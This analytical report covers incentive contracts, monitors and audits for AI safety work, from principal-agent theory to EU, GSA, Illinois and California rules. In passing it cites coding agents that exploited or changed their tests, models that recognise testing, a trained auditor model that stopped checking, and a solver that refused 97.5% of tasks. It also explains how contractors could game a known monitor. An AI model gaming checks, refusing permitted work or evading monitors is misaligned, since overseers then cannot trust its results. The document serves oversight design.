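Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Workers have limited time and attention, so a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid for their pupils' test scores, for instance, may spend less time teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

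A bonus for a low violation count can do the same to AI safety. Suppose the contractor's safety team has 100 working days. It can spend them preventing everyday rule violations, which the buyer's monitor counts, or rare, serious failures, which the monitor doesn't detect. The system handles 100,000 conversations a year, and each violation costs the buyer $100.

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Flat fee | Bonus for few violations |
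|---|---|---|
| Days spent on everyday violations | 50 | 90 |
| Days spent on serious failures | 50 | 10 |
| Violations in the year | 300 | 100 |
| Chance of the $5 million incident | 4% | 9% |
| Expected harm | $230,000 | $460,000 |

The violation count falls by two-thirds while expected harm doubles. A buyer that looks only at the count will think the bonus worked.

The linear model of outcome pay shows how much weaker the incentive should be. In that model, the contractor's best share of the measured result was 1 / (1 + *rks*), where *r* is its risk aversion, *k* is how fast the cost of work rises and *s* is the noise. Now suppose the contractor would do some unmeasured work anyway, for the sake of its reputation, but each extra unit of measured work displaces *d* units of it. The buyer values a unit of unmeasured work *v* times as highly as a unit of measured work. If *k* is the same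 for both, Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution becomes

*b* = (1 − *vd*) / (1 + *rks*(1 − *d*²))

With *rks* equal to 1 and no displacement, the best share is one half, as before. If *d* is 0.2 and *v* is 4, it falls to about one tenth. With *d* still at 0.2 and *v* at 5, it falls to zero and the buyer should pay a flat fee. A flat fee is then best even if the measure has no noise, so an accurate monitor is not enough to justify a bonus.

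Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to some people and the rest to others. A buyer could pay one firm a bonus for reducing violations and another a flat fee to look for serious failures. The second firm would still need an audit of its work, since the flat fee gives it no reason to look hard. Dividing the work this way fails if the same engineers have to fix both kinds of problem.

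### Why a known monitor is easier to pass

A contractor can also do nothing useful and work only on passing the check. This is easiest when the monitor is fixed and the contractor has a copy, because the contractor can run the monitor on its own records, rewrite whatever it flags and try again.

Suppose contractors can try several versions of their records on the $5,000 monitor from the running example, each attempt costs nothing, and the results are independent.

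| Illustration (invented numbers): attempts | Careful contractors pass | Careless contractors pass | Buyer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 35% | $345,000 |
| 2 | 98% | 58% | $494,000 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 73% | $740,000 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 88% | $1.73 million |

With a second attempt, the contract already costs more than the $400,000 of harm the work prevents. The monitor's software is the same in every row, so the buyer would learn little from an error rate the vendor measured on untouched records.

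AI developers often see models game their checks during training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which coding agents exploited or changed the tests that scored their work, and others in which training on human ratings made people more likely to approve wrong answers. A contractor can get the same result without meaning to cheat. If it builds ten versions of a system and ships the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it may have picked the version whose faults the monitor misses. The problem is worse when models can recognise that they are being tested.

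Hiding the test questions keeps the contractor from rehearsing them. The buyer can publish the standard, so that the contractor knows what work to do, and draw fresh cases from a large private pool. The buyer should report only an overall verdict, because case-by-case results would gradually reveal the pool. Changing the monitor works similarly, but the buyer has to measure its error rates again after each change.

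Smaller bonuses make gaming less profitable, but in a pass-or-fail contract the buyer can cut them only so far. The bonuses in the running example are already the smallest that work. Weaker incentives are more useful where the contractor would do much of the work anyway, or where the buyer can shift some of the pay to a measure that is harder to fake.

### Where to aim the audits

Audits can make an easily faked measure usable again. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a lender that scores applicants who may lie. In most earlier models of this problem, the lender's only remedy was to put less weight on whatever applicants could fake. In this paper, the lender can audit each kind of claim at a different rate.

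In their example, an applicant just misses the lender's cut-off. Earning a credential would cost 0.6, inflating a reported income 0.3, and misstating assets 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender detects 5% of lies, the expected cost of misstating assets is 0.2 plus 5% of 2, or 0.3, so the applicant misstates assets. If it detects 40%, that expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

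The contractor's expected loss from being caught must at least equal what it saves by cheating, as with White and Hanley's fines for farmers. The next table applies this rule to a contractor that would lose $400,000 if caught.

| Illustration (invented numbers): how to pass | Cost to the contractor | Saving over doing the work | Detection rate that removes the temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the safety work | $200,000 | | |
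| Forge the test log | $20,000 | $180,000 | 45% |
| Relabel violations as harmless | $80,000 | $120,000 | 30% |

A buyer that checks only the test log, at the full 45%, gains nothing, because the contractor will relabel violations instead. Checking one record is therefore worth more if the buyer also checks the other. This makes it difficult to plan inspections when a buyer has few inspectors and many contractors that can each cheat in several ways. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard under a fixed cap on inspections, but easy if the buyer can purchase any number of them at a constant price.

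The buyer should aim extra checks where they will deter the most harm, which may not be where the largest fraud is. Deterring a fraud that saves the contractor $380,000 would require a 95% detection rate, and the same inspectors might deter several smaller frauds instead. Some cheating will remain even under the best policy, so a buyer that catches a cheat shouldn't conclude that its audits have failed.

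Too many checks also do harm, because audits sometimes accuse honest contractors. Once checks are frequent enough to deter cheating, more of them only add false accusations. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, a buyer that isn't harmed by false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while someone who counts everyone's losses would choose more checks and milder penalties.

Hiding the audit rate is less useful than hiding the test questions. Contractors respond to the rate they expect, so a buyer that audits 45% of test logs but leads contractors to expect 30% deters less cheating than one that announces 45%. Secrecy could still help if contractors are especially afraid of unknown risks, but the model leaves out that fear. The model also assumes that the chance of detection depends on which record someone fakes, not on how large the fake is. These results come from theory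 and simulations of applicants facing a score, so they can help plan audits of AI contractors but don't show how those contractors behave.

### An auditor that decides when to audit

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the buyer commits to its audit rates, but Agarwal and colleagues do not. In their game, an AI model called the "solver" can give an honest answer or a persuasive wrong one, and another model, the "auditor", chooses whether to check. Economists have long used games like this to model crime and policing, and it fits a contractor and an auditor equally well.

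Let *c* be what the contractor saves by skipping the work and *L* what it loses if an audit exposes it. The auditor pays *m* for each audit, earns *R* for catching a careless contractor, and loses *F* if it audits one that did the work. An audit always reveals the truth. If *c* is less than *L* and *m* is less than *R*, neither side can settle on doing the same thing every time. As in the conservation agreements, an auditor that trusted the contractor would stop checking. In the only equilibrium, both act at random:

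chance of an audit = *c* / *L*

chance that the contractor does the work = (*R* − *m*) / (*R* + *F*)

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, because the audit rate has to leave the contractor indifferent between doing the work and skipping it, and the contractor's rate of work has to leave the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing. In the table, *c* is $200,000 and *F* is zero.

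| Illustration (invented numbers) | Chance of an audit | Chance the contractor does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if caught $400,000, reward per catch $300,000, audit price $60,000 | 50% | 80% |
| Loss if caught doubles to $800,000 | 25% | 80% |
| Reward per catch doubles to $600,000 | 50% | 90% |
| Audit price halves to $30,000 | 50% | 90% |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits and leaves the amount of safety work unchanged. At first the larger penalty would deter contractors from skipping work, but the auditor would then catch almost nobody and audit less until skipping became tempting again. Economists have long called this the paradox of penalties.

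In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, people followed the theory only partly. Higher punishment reduced inspection, as predicted, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts. So larger penalties probably do some good even when the auditor is free to audit less. The paradox disappears if the buyer commits to an audit rate, for instance by hiring the auditor in advance.

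In a version of the game where audits can return wrong verdicts, a large enough reward for catches leads the auditor to check everyone all the time, because false convictions earn it as much as true ones. The contractor then always does the work, but the buyer pays for far more audits than it needs.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as a solver and an auditor. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote code or declined. The auditor then either wrote one test meant to expose a bug in that code or stayed silent. In the researchers' own scoring, correct answers earned the most points, declining earned a few, and undetected errors lost the most.

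During training, a control program chose among eight sets of rewards for the two models. It tried them all, then favoured those that had recently led to a high score. The researchers compared this adaptive method with two fixed sets of rewards and with training the solver alone for the same total number of training steps. They counted it as a "hallucination" whenever the solver submitted code that failed the real tests.

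| Training method | Share of held-out attempts with wrong code |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards with several grades | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of zero or one | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The reported 52% reduction is from 59.8%, for the best alternative, to 28.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of 400 newer problems, the adaptive method produced wrong code for 56.75%, compared with 84% for rewards of zero or one, a reported reduction of 32%.

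Much of the gain came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with rewards of zero or one. It chose well which problems to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 99% of those problems, compared with 85% of all problems. But a buyer that paid only for a low error rate could easily end up with a system that refuses too much work. In another run, the researchers trained a solver alone with a small reward for declining, and it declined 97.5% of the time.

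A little over halfway through training, the auditor trained with the fixed graded rewards had almost stopped auditing and stayed silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues use the theory to explain this, arguing that the auditor had less reason to look for errors as the solver improved. But the solver still got about 60% of the held-out attempts wrong, so there were plenty of errors to find. The size of the rewards probably mattered too, because the penalty for an invalid test was twice the reward for a catch, and there was no penalty for staying silent about a bug.

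The experiment therefore shows that a fixed reward can train an auditor to stop checking, and that changing the rewards during training can improve results. It is weak evidence of how large the gain would be, even for similar models, because the researchers ran each method only once.

The experiment shows even less about contracts between firms. A firm can plan ahead, refuse a contract, go bankrupt or take its buyer to court, whereas training only nudges a model towards whatever earned rewards. Rewards in training are also free, so the experiment can't show how much rent a contractor would keep. Programming tests quickly reveal who was right, but a safety buyer usually can't count on finding out so soon. And a contractor would probably not sign a contract that let the buyer change the bonus 80 times, as the control program could. If it did sign, it might hide what it could do to get better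 terms later, as the farmers in White and Hanley's model do.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The auditor in the solver-auditor game gains from finding the truth, but in many real markets the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting a problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013).

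Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new licence every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $210 to $320 at the time), while a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Some of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or left the business because they couldn't make money from accurate reports.

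The experiment covered 473 factories over two years, and 233 of them got a reformed audit system. The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these factories at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Other experts repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, usually within about a week. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate third earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate third earned 52,500.

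The next table shows how many readings of airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| Factories | In the auditors' reports | In the independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor, paid centrally | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many factories as just inside the limit. The reform cut this excess from 54 percentage points to about 25, so the reports became much more honest but not fully accurate. Factories in the reformed system also polluted less by the end. This matters more than the better reports because it shows that the factories expected honest audits to have consequences.

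More inspections alone did much less. In a second part of the experiment, the state doubled its own inspections of some factories, from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this is because an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty. An AI buyer that doubles its audits without saying what follows a failed one may also see little improvement.

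The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because random assignment, central pay and rechecks were introduced together. The auditors also earned more than under the old system, when factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Repeating an AI audit is harder than measuring a chimney's smoke again, because the contractor may have changed the system and its records within the week, so the buyer would need a saved copy of both.

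Still, AI buyers could gain a lot. Suppose the $60,000 audit in the running example passes 60% of careless contractors instead of 10%, because the auditor wants to keep its client. The buyer's expected payment then rises from $283,500 to about $603,000, well above the value of the safety work. Repeating one audit in five at the same price would add $12,000. If this and independent hiring brought the rate back to 10%, the buyer would save far more than that.

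Central payment may not be enough to make AI auditors independent. An auditor that needs the developer's permission to see inside its systems has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whoever pays. The contract should therefore guarantee access in advance and prevent the contractor from vetoing the choice of auditor.

### What to reward an auditor for

An auditor is itself a contractor whose work the buyer can't fully see. Bova et al. (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors for the problems they find would destroy the market for good AI audits.

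In their model, a government requires AI companies to use an auditor but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. A good auditor spends more on tools and staff and, in the main simulations, detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time, while a bad one never detects it. Companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to be safe. The simulations follow 50 auditors and 50 companies, which tend to copy whatever has worked well for others.

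If the government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, good auditors can't recover their costs. Companies behave safely when they see that an auditor is good, so the auditor earns no bounties. Auditors then stop investing in good audits, and companies become unsafe again. Spending more on bounties doesn't help, because good auditors still have nobody to catch. Bounties also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent problems.

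Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Good auditors then earn money for deterring bad behaviour as well as for catching it. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing. In the simulations, many auditors became good and companies became safer, though some auditors occasionally lapsed once companies behaved well.

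This depends on the government being able to discover missed problems by itself, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only some of them, the pass-or-fail formula would apply to the auditor, and the payment would have to be at least the extra cost of a good audit divided by the chance of discovery. If a good audit costs $50,000 more than a superficial one and the government would discover one miss in five, the auditor must have at least $250,000 to lose. Some of that can be future business. An auditor that would lose $200,000 of future business after a miss needs a fee of only about $50,000 on top of its ordinary costs.

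Companies also have to know how good their auditor is before they choose how to behave, and good audits have to be accurate enough to change that choice. Where the risk from AI is low, strict auditing slows useful development for little benefit, and very large payments to auditors make this worse. But this slowdown matters less when AI companies can do more harm to outsiders.

Many software companies pay bounties to outsiders who find security flaws, and Bova et al. note that these programmes are effective. But the companies run them voluntarily and mostly just have to fix what people find. If a buyer withheld a contractor's bonus because of such reports, the contractor would have a reason to avoid the most capable testers.

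Nobody has tested this model on real AI auditors. The Gujarat reform resembles the model's recommended scheme, with a fixed fee, random rechecks and lower pay for inaccurate reports, so the experiment gives the idea some support. But the experiment didn't include bounties, so it doesn't show that they would have done worse.

### Who controls the monitor

Whoever sets up an automated monitor still has a career to protect. If the contractor supplies the monitor and loses its bonus when the monitor raises too many alarms, it has the same conflict of interest as a factory that hires its own auditor.

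The contractor can game the check without falsifying anything. It can raise the score at which the monitor sounds an alarm, and truthfully say that this reduces false alarms. Suppose the change raises the share of careful contractors that pass from 85% to 97%, and the share of careless ones from 35% to 80%. The buyer's expected payment then rises from $345,000 to about $1.15 million. The contractor could also leave its system's worst failures out of the examples used to train or test the monitor. Or it could use a monitor built on the same model as the system, which may share the system's blind spots.

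A buyer can avoid most of this by running its own monitor on a copy of the logs or having a third party do so. That isn't always possible with a probe, because the contractor may have good reasons not to share its model's internal numbers. In that case, the buyer should at least set the alarm threshold and keep its own labelled examples for testing the probe.

The buyer can also plant violations to see whether the monitor reports them. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed in 2012 that such tests can keep a human monitor honest. If a contractor claims that its monitor catches 90% of violations, but the monitor reports only 60 of 100 planted ones, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The planted violations have to look like ordinary use, or the contractor can tune the monitor to catch them and little else.

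Planted cases test the monitor only on the kinds of violation the buyer thought of, so the buyer should also review a random sample of what the monitor passed. Agarwal and colleagues propose this for training, with the sample drawn in secret after the monitor has decided. Any missed violation counts against both the system and the monitor, so neither gains when the monitor fails to report one. If reviewers check 2% of the conversations the monitor passed, each violation they find stands for about 50. Finding ten would suggest about 500 in total, though the true number could easily be anywhere from 240 to 920.

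The contractor can still use its own monitor to stop harm as it happens, as long as the bonus doesn't depend on that monitor's alarms. If the buyer bases the bonus on its own random reviews, the contractor has a reason to make the monitor accurate, because each violation it prevents leaves one fewer for the reviewers to find.

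## How do AI contracts and laws make this choice today?

Governments mostly require safety work rather than good results, and most of their checks rely on experts. Private contracts more often pay for outcomes, but only ones that are easy to count. Insurance is the closest match to the running example's bonus for passing a check.

### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) contains clauses that public bodies can attach to a contract for high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. It is a working document, and no buyer has to use it. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a light version for less risky systems.

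The clauses mainly require actions. Before delivery, the supplier must identify the risks, take measures against them, and test the system against pass marks set in advance. It must hand over its test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Like the teachers' photographs in Rajasthan, these records show that the work was done but not how well. The supplier itself also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a lenient supplier can comply with less work than the buyer expected.

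Outcomes matter in two places. An annex leaves space for the buyer to state the accuracy it requires. The supplier must also cover claims from outsiders whose intellectual property, data protection or similar rights the system infringes. The clauses make no exception for careful suppliers, so the supplier bears the risk of infringement that care would not have prevented.

The main contract determines who pays for other harm, because the model clauses leave payment, acceptance and liability to it, as Sanchez-Graells notes in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. He mainly objects that the clauses, by design, set no substantive requirements for developing or using AI. For example, the accuracy annex is empty, so it doesn't help a buyer that doesn't know what accuracy to demand.

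The buyer may audit the supplier once a year or when the system changes substantially. Its auditors can interview staff and visit the supplier's premises. The buyer can hire an independent auditor at its own expense, which avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. The system must also keep automatic logs, but real-time access to them is an optional clause. A buyer that omits this clause can't count on running its own monitor during the contract.

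A supplier that fails the audit gets a reasonable time to repair the defects, and is in default only if it doesn't repair them. This protects suppliers that made an honest mistake, but it weakens the incentive to do the work on time. Suppose the contractor in the running example skips the $200,000 of safety work, waits for the $60,000 audit, and does the work only if it fails. Since 10% of careless contractors pass, waiting saves it $20,000 on average. To remove the incentive to wait, a failed audit would have to cost the contractor about $23,500 on top of the work. If the buyer audited only half the time, that figure would rise to about $259,000.

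Under the clauses, the buyer normally reimburses the supplier's own audit expenses, but not if the audit finds a breach. The buyer may also publish the audit's conclusions. A supplier with many public customers may fear publication more than losing the reimbursement. For other suppliers, the main contract should probably include a penalty for failing the first audit, even if they repair the defects.

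### US federal contracts

While drafting its clause for language models, the GSA switched from requiring outcomes to requiring actions. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that a June draft required contractors to ensure a model was truthful and politically neutral. The final clause requires only reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective.

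Under the draft, a contractor might have been in breach because of false answers that even careful work could not have prevented. Now the government bears that risk if the contractor's efforts were reasonable. But unreasonable effort is much harder for the government to prove than a false answer. FedScoop reports that the GSA changed its policy after more than 75 comments and critical feedback from industry.

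The government's own checks are largely automated. The government can test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problems. A cheap, noisy test is more useful to a buyer with this power, because the buyer can act on a bad result without proving a breach. But the contractor then bears some of the risk of error, since a false alarm could interrupt the use of a good model.

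A monitor may have few records to check. When a system works through intermediate steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps it records, but MeriTalk notes that this doesn't include an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The final clause also excludes metadata and logs from its definition of a model's data outputs, according to Mondaq. An agency that wants thorough monitoring would probably have to negotiate for more records.

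The contractor must report within seven days any change that significantly weakens safeguards or makes answers worse, so the government knows when its earlier tests may be out of date. It must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours of learning about them. Because the 72 hours start only when the contractor learns of a violation, a contractor that monitors its system less has less to report.

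The clause requires a contractor to look into whether its subcontractors can handle government data safely. According to Legal 500, the contractor can show this with existing audits, certificates or the subcontractors' own attestations. An attestation costs almost nothing, but it doesn't show that a subcontractor is careful, since a careless one could sign it just as easily.

### Warranties and insurance

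Much like a performance warranty, Munich Re's policy pays when an AI system misses an agreed accuracy or error rate. Outcome pay works best in cases like this, because accuracy is easy to measure over thousands of cases. Munich Re bears the risk, so the policy encourages the developer to be careful only if Munich Re charges more to insure riskier systems or the developer bears part of the loss.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the start-up that combines audits with insurance, can reward actions through its prices. Suppose an insurer covers the $5 million incident in the running example and charges $500,000, the expected loss if the insured company skips the safety work. The insurer must offer a discount of at least $235,300 for passing the audit to make the work worthwhile for the insured company. On average, the audit and the discount cost the insurer about $283,500, and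 the work saves it $400,000 in claims.

Few insurers could calculate such a discount today, since most don't yet price the risks of AI agents separately.

Many suppliers' standard terms cap what the customer can recover, which is the opposite of what a warranty does. A large buyer can sometimes refuse such terms. For instance, the GSA clause overrides the contractor's commercial agreements, and according to Mondaq this will probably remain a concern for industry. A small company that buys the same model usually has to accept the supplier's terms.

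### Prices per result and bounties

Some sellers of customer-service agents charge for each conversation the agent resolves. The seller bears the cost of every failure, including those caused by bad luck, so it has good reason to make the agent effective.

A seller paid for each resolved conversation may have no reason to make the system safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price is $1 per resolution and that the agent could resolve 2,000 more conversations a year by granting refunds against the buyer's policy. The seller would earn an extra $2,000. If each refund cost $50, the buyer would lose $100,000. The contract should therefore count a conversation as resolved only if the agent also followed the buyer's rules, and someone other than the seller should do the counting.

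Paying per result is also an expensive way to stop a provider from secretly swapping in a weaker model. Velasevic and colleagues compare two models that succeed in 61% and 50% of tasks. If the stronger one cost $1 per task to run and the weaker one 30 cents, the provider would prefer the stronger model only if each success earned it at least about $6.40, which averages about $3.90 per task. With a flat fee and a bonus for at least 56 successes in 100 tasks, the customer would pay only about $1.13 per task. Paying per result costs more because most of the money goes to successes that the weaker model would also have achieved.

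Under a bounty, a company pays outsiders for each safety fault they report, provided it can confirm the fault. The company therefore doesn't need to know how hard anyone worked, but the testers bear the risk of searching for weeks and finding nothing.

Bounties can be a cheap way to find faults, but the number of reports is a poor measure of a contractor's care. A contractor may receive few reports because its system is sound or because its rewards are too small to attract good testers. A buyer could instead require the contractor to fix each confirmed fault by a deadline, which an auditor can check.

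### Illinois requires yearly audits

In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before the requirement applies.

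Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and has adequate internal controls to ensure compliance. A central duty is to write, publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must cover, including risk assessments, cybersecurity and outside evaluations. Because the developer writes the framework, it has a large say in the standard it must meet. A company with an unambitious framework could pass the audit every year without reducing the risk much.

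According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Most outside evaluators had much worse access at the start of 2026. An audit of internal controls probably needs at least the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, which they expect to cost $1 million or more.

The law also has rules to keep auditors independent. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's fee is an exception, but it can't depend on the audit's results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer still hires the auditor, who may lose next year's work by giving an unfavorable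 verdict, as in Gujarat.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so the consequences of a bad audit for a developer depend largely on that office. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving the report. A customer that wants to base payments on the audit should ask for the full report in its own contract, since the summary may leave out findings that matter to the customer.

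### California regulates the auditors

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires AI companies to hire one. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in AI risk. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible, and says California is acting because the federal government is unable or unwilling to.

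The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these auditors to charge market rates to the companies they assess, if the payment doesn't depend on the result. It gives no reason for this, but the likely one is that the state would otherwise have to pay. Applicants choose and describe their own benchmarks, technologies and methods, so they could combine expert judgment with automated monitoring.

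SB 813 also affects who pays after an accident. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive in judging how careful the company was. The court can consider the audit as well as the harm, which is close to Holmstrom's advice to use every signal that provides extra information about the work.

In the running example, an audit should count as evidence but not settle the case. Suppose a court starts out thinking the contractor is equally likely to have been careful or careless. After an incident, it would be only 17% confident that the contractor had been careful. If the contractor had also passed the audit, and the audit's errors were unrelated to incidents, the court's confidence would rise to about 66%. But if the auditor wanted to keep its client and passed 60% of careless contractors, the court's confidence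 would rise to only about 24%. The court therefore needs to know who chose the auditor, as well as the audit result.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. Registered auditors may not have interests or relationships that could reasonably impair their independence, and the public can report misconduct, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

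The legislature weakened one rule before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

The registry could have a stronger effect by putting auditors' profits at risk. An auditor that earns a profit of $25,000 on each of ten audits a year could lose $250,000 if it were removed, which is the amount needed to make thorough audits worthwhile in the earlier example. But that example assumed that the government discovers one in five missed problems, and an agency that depends on complaints from the public may discover far fewer.

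### Voluntary promises

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for an outside auditor. A company that ignores the auditor risks its reputation, but not a fine or a lost bonus. A buyer could make the promise enforceable by writing it into a contract and tying a payment to a stated audit result.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Six METR employees already do so at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators can notice a change that an annual audit would miss for months, and can ask the engineers about it the same week. But unlike monitoring software, they can't read every conversation, and they need the company's continuing cooperation.

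### What current practice favours

| Instrument | What it pays for or requires | Main check | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Safety work, plus any accuracy targets the buyer adds | Expert audit, at most yearly unless the system changes | Time for repairs, then default |
| GSA clause | Reasonable efforts and prompt notices | Government's automated tests, contractor's reports | Suspension or termination |
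| Munich Re's policy | A target for accuracy or errors | Measured results | Insurer pays |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policy | Safety, through a lower premium | Expert audit | Higher premium |
| Price per result | Completed tasks | Count of results | No payment for that task |
| Safety bounty | Faults that outsiders report | Company confirms the fault | No payment if there is no fault |
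| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with safety duties | Yearly expert audit | Attorney general may act |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary audits by recognised experts | Auditor's chosen methods | Audit counts as evidence in court |
| California AB 1405 | Honest and independent auditing | Registration, complaints and state investigations | Auditor can lose its registration |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Outside auditor | No legal penalty |
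| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders | Experts inside the company | Damage to reputation |

Governments tend to focus on actions rather than outcomes, and to rely on experts rather than software for checks. The clearest examples of paying for outcomes come from the private sector, and they cover things people can count, such as accuracy, completed tasks and confirmed faults. This fits the theory, which favours paying for outcomes when results are frequent and checking the work when harm is rare and serious. The main exception to expert checking is the GSA clause, which relies more on software than on visiting experts.

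Practice differs further from the theory in what happens after a check. In the running example, the contractor loses a bonus of known size if it fails the check. The EU clauses and the Illinois law leave much of the consequence to a separate contract or a public official, so a contractor can't easily tell what it would lose by skipping the work. According to Sanchez-Graells, the EU takes this approach because buyers have to adapt the clauses to each contract.

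Yearly audits are also infrequent for products that can change within weeks, and Illinois won't require even those until 2028. MultiState says the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. Only a few hundred people do such work full-time, so requiring audits sooner or more often might have led to many rushed audits.

California's SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, so that they don't pay for the same work twice. A developer might then use its Illinois audit in California, and perhaps show it to its insurer and customers too. That would spread the cost over many buyers, but they would all miss any fault the auditor missed.
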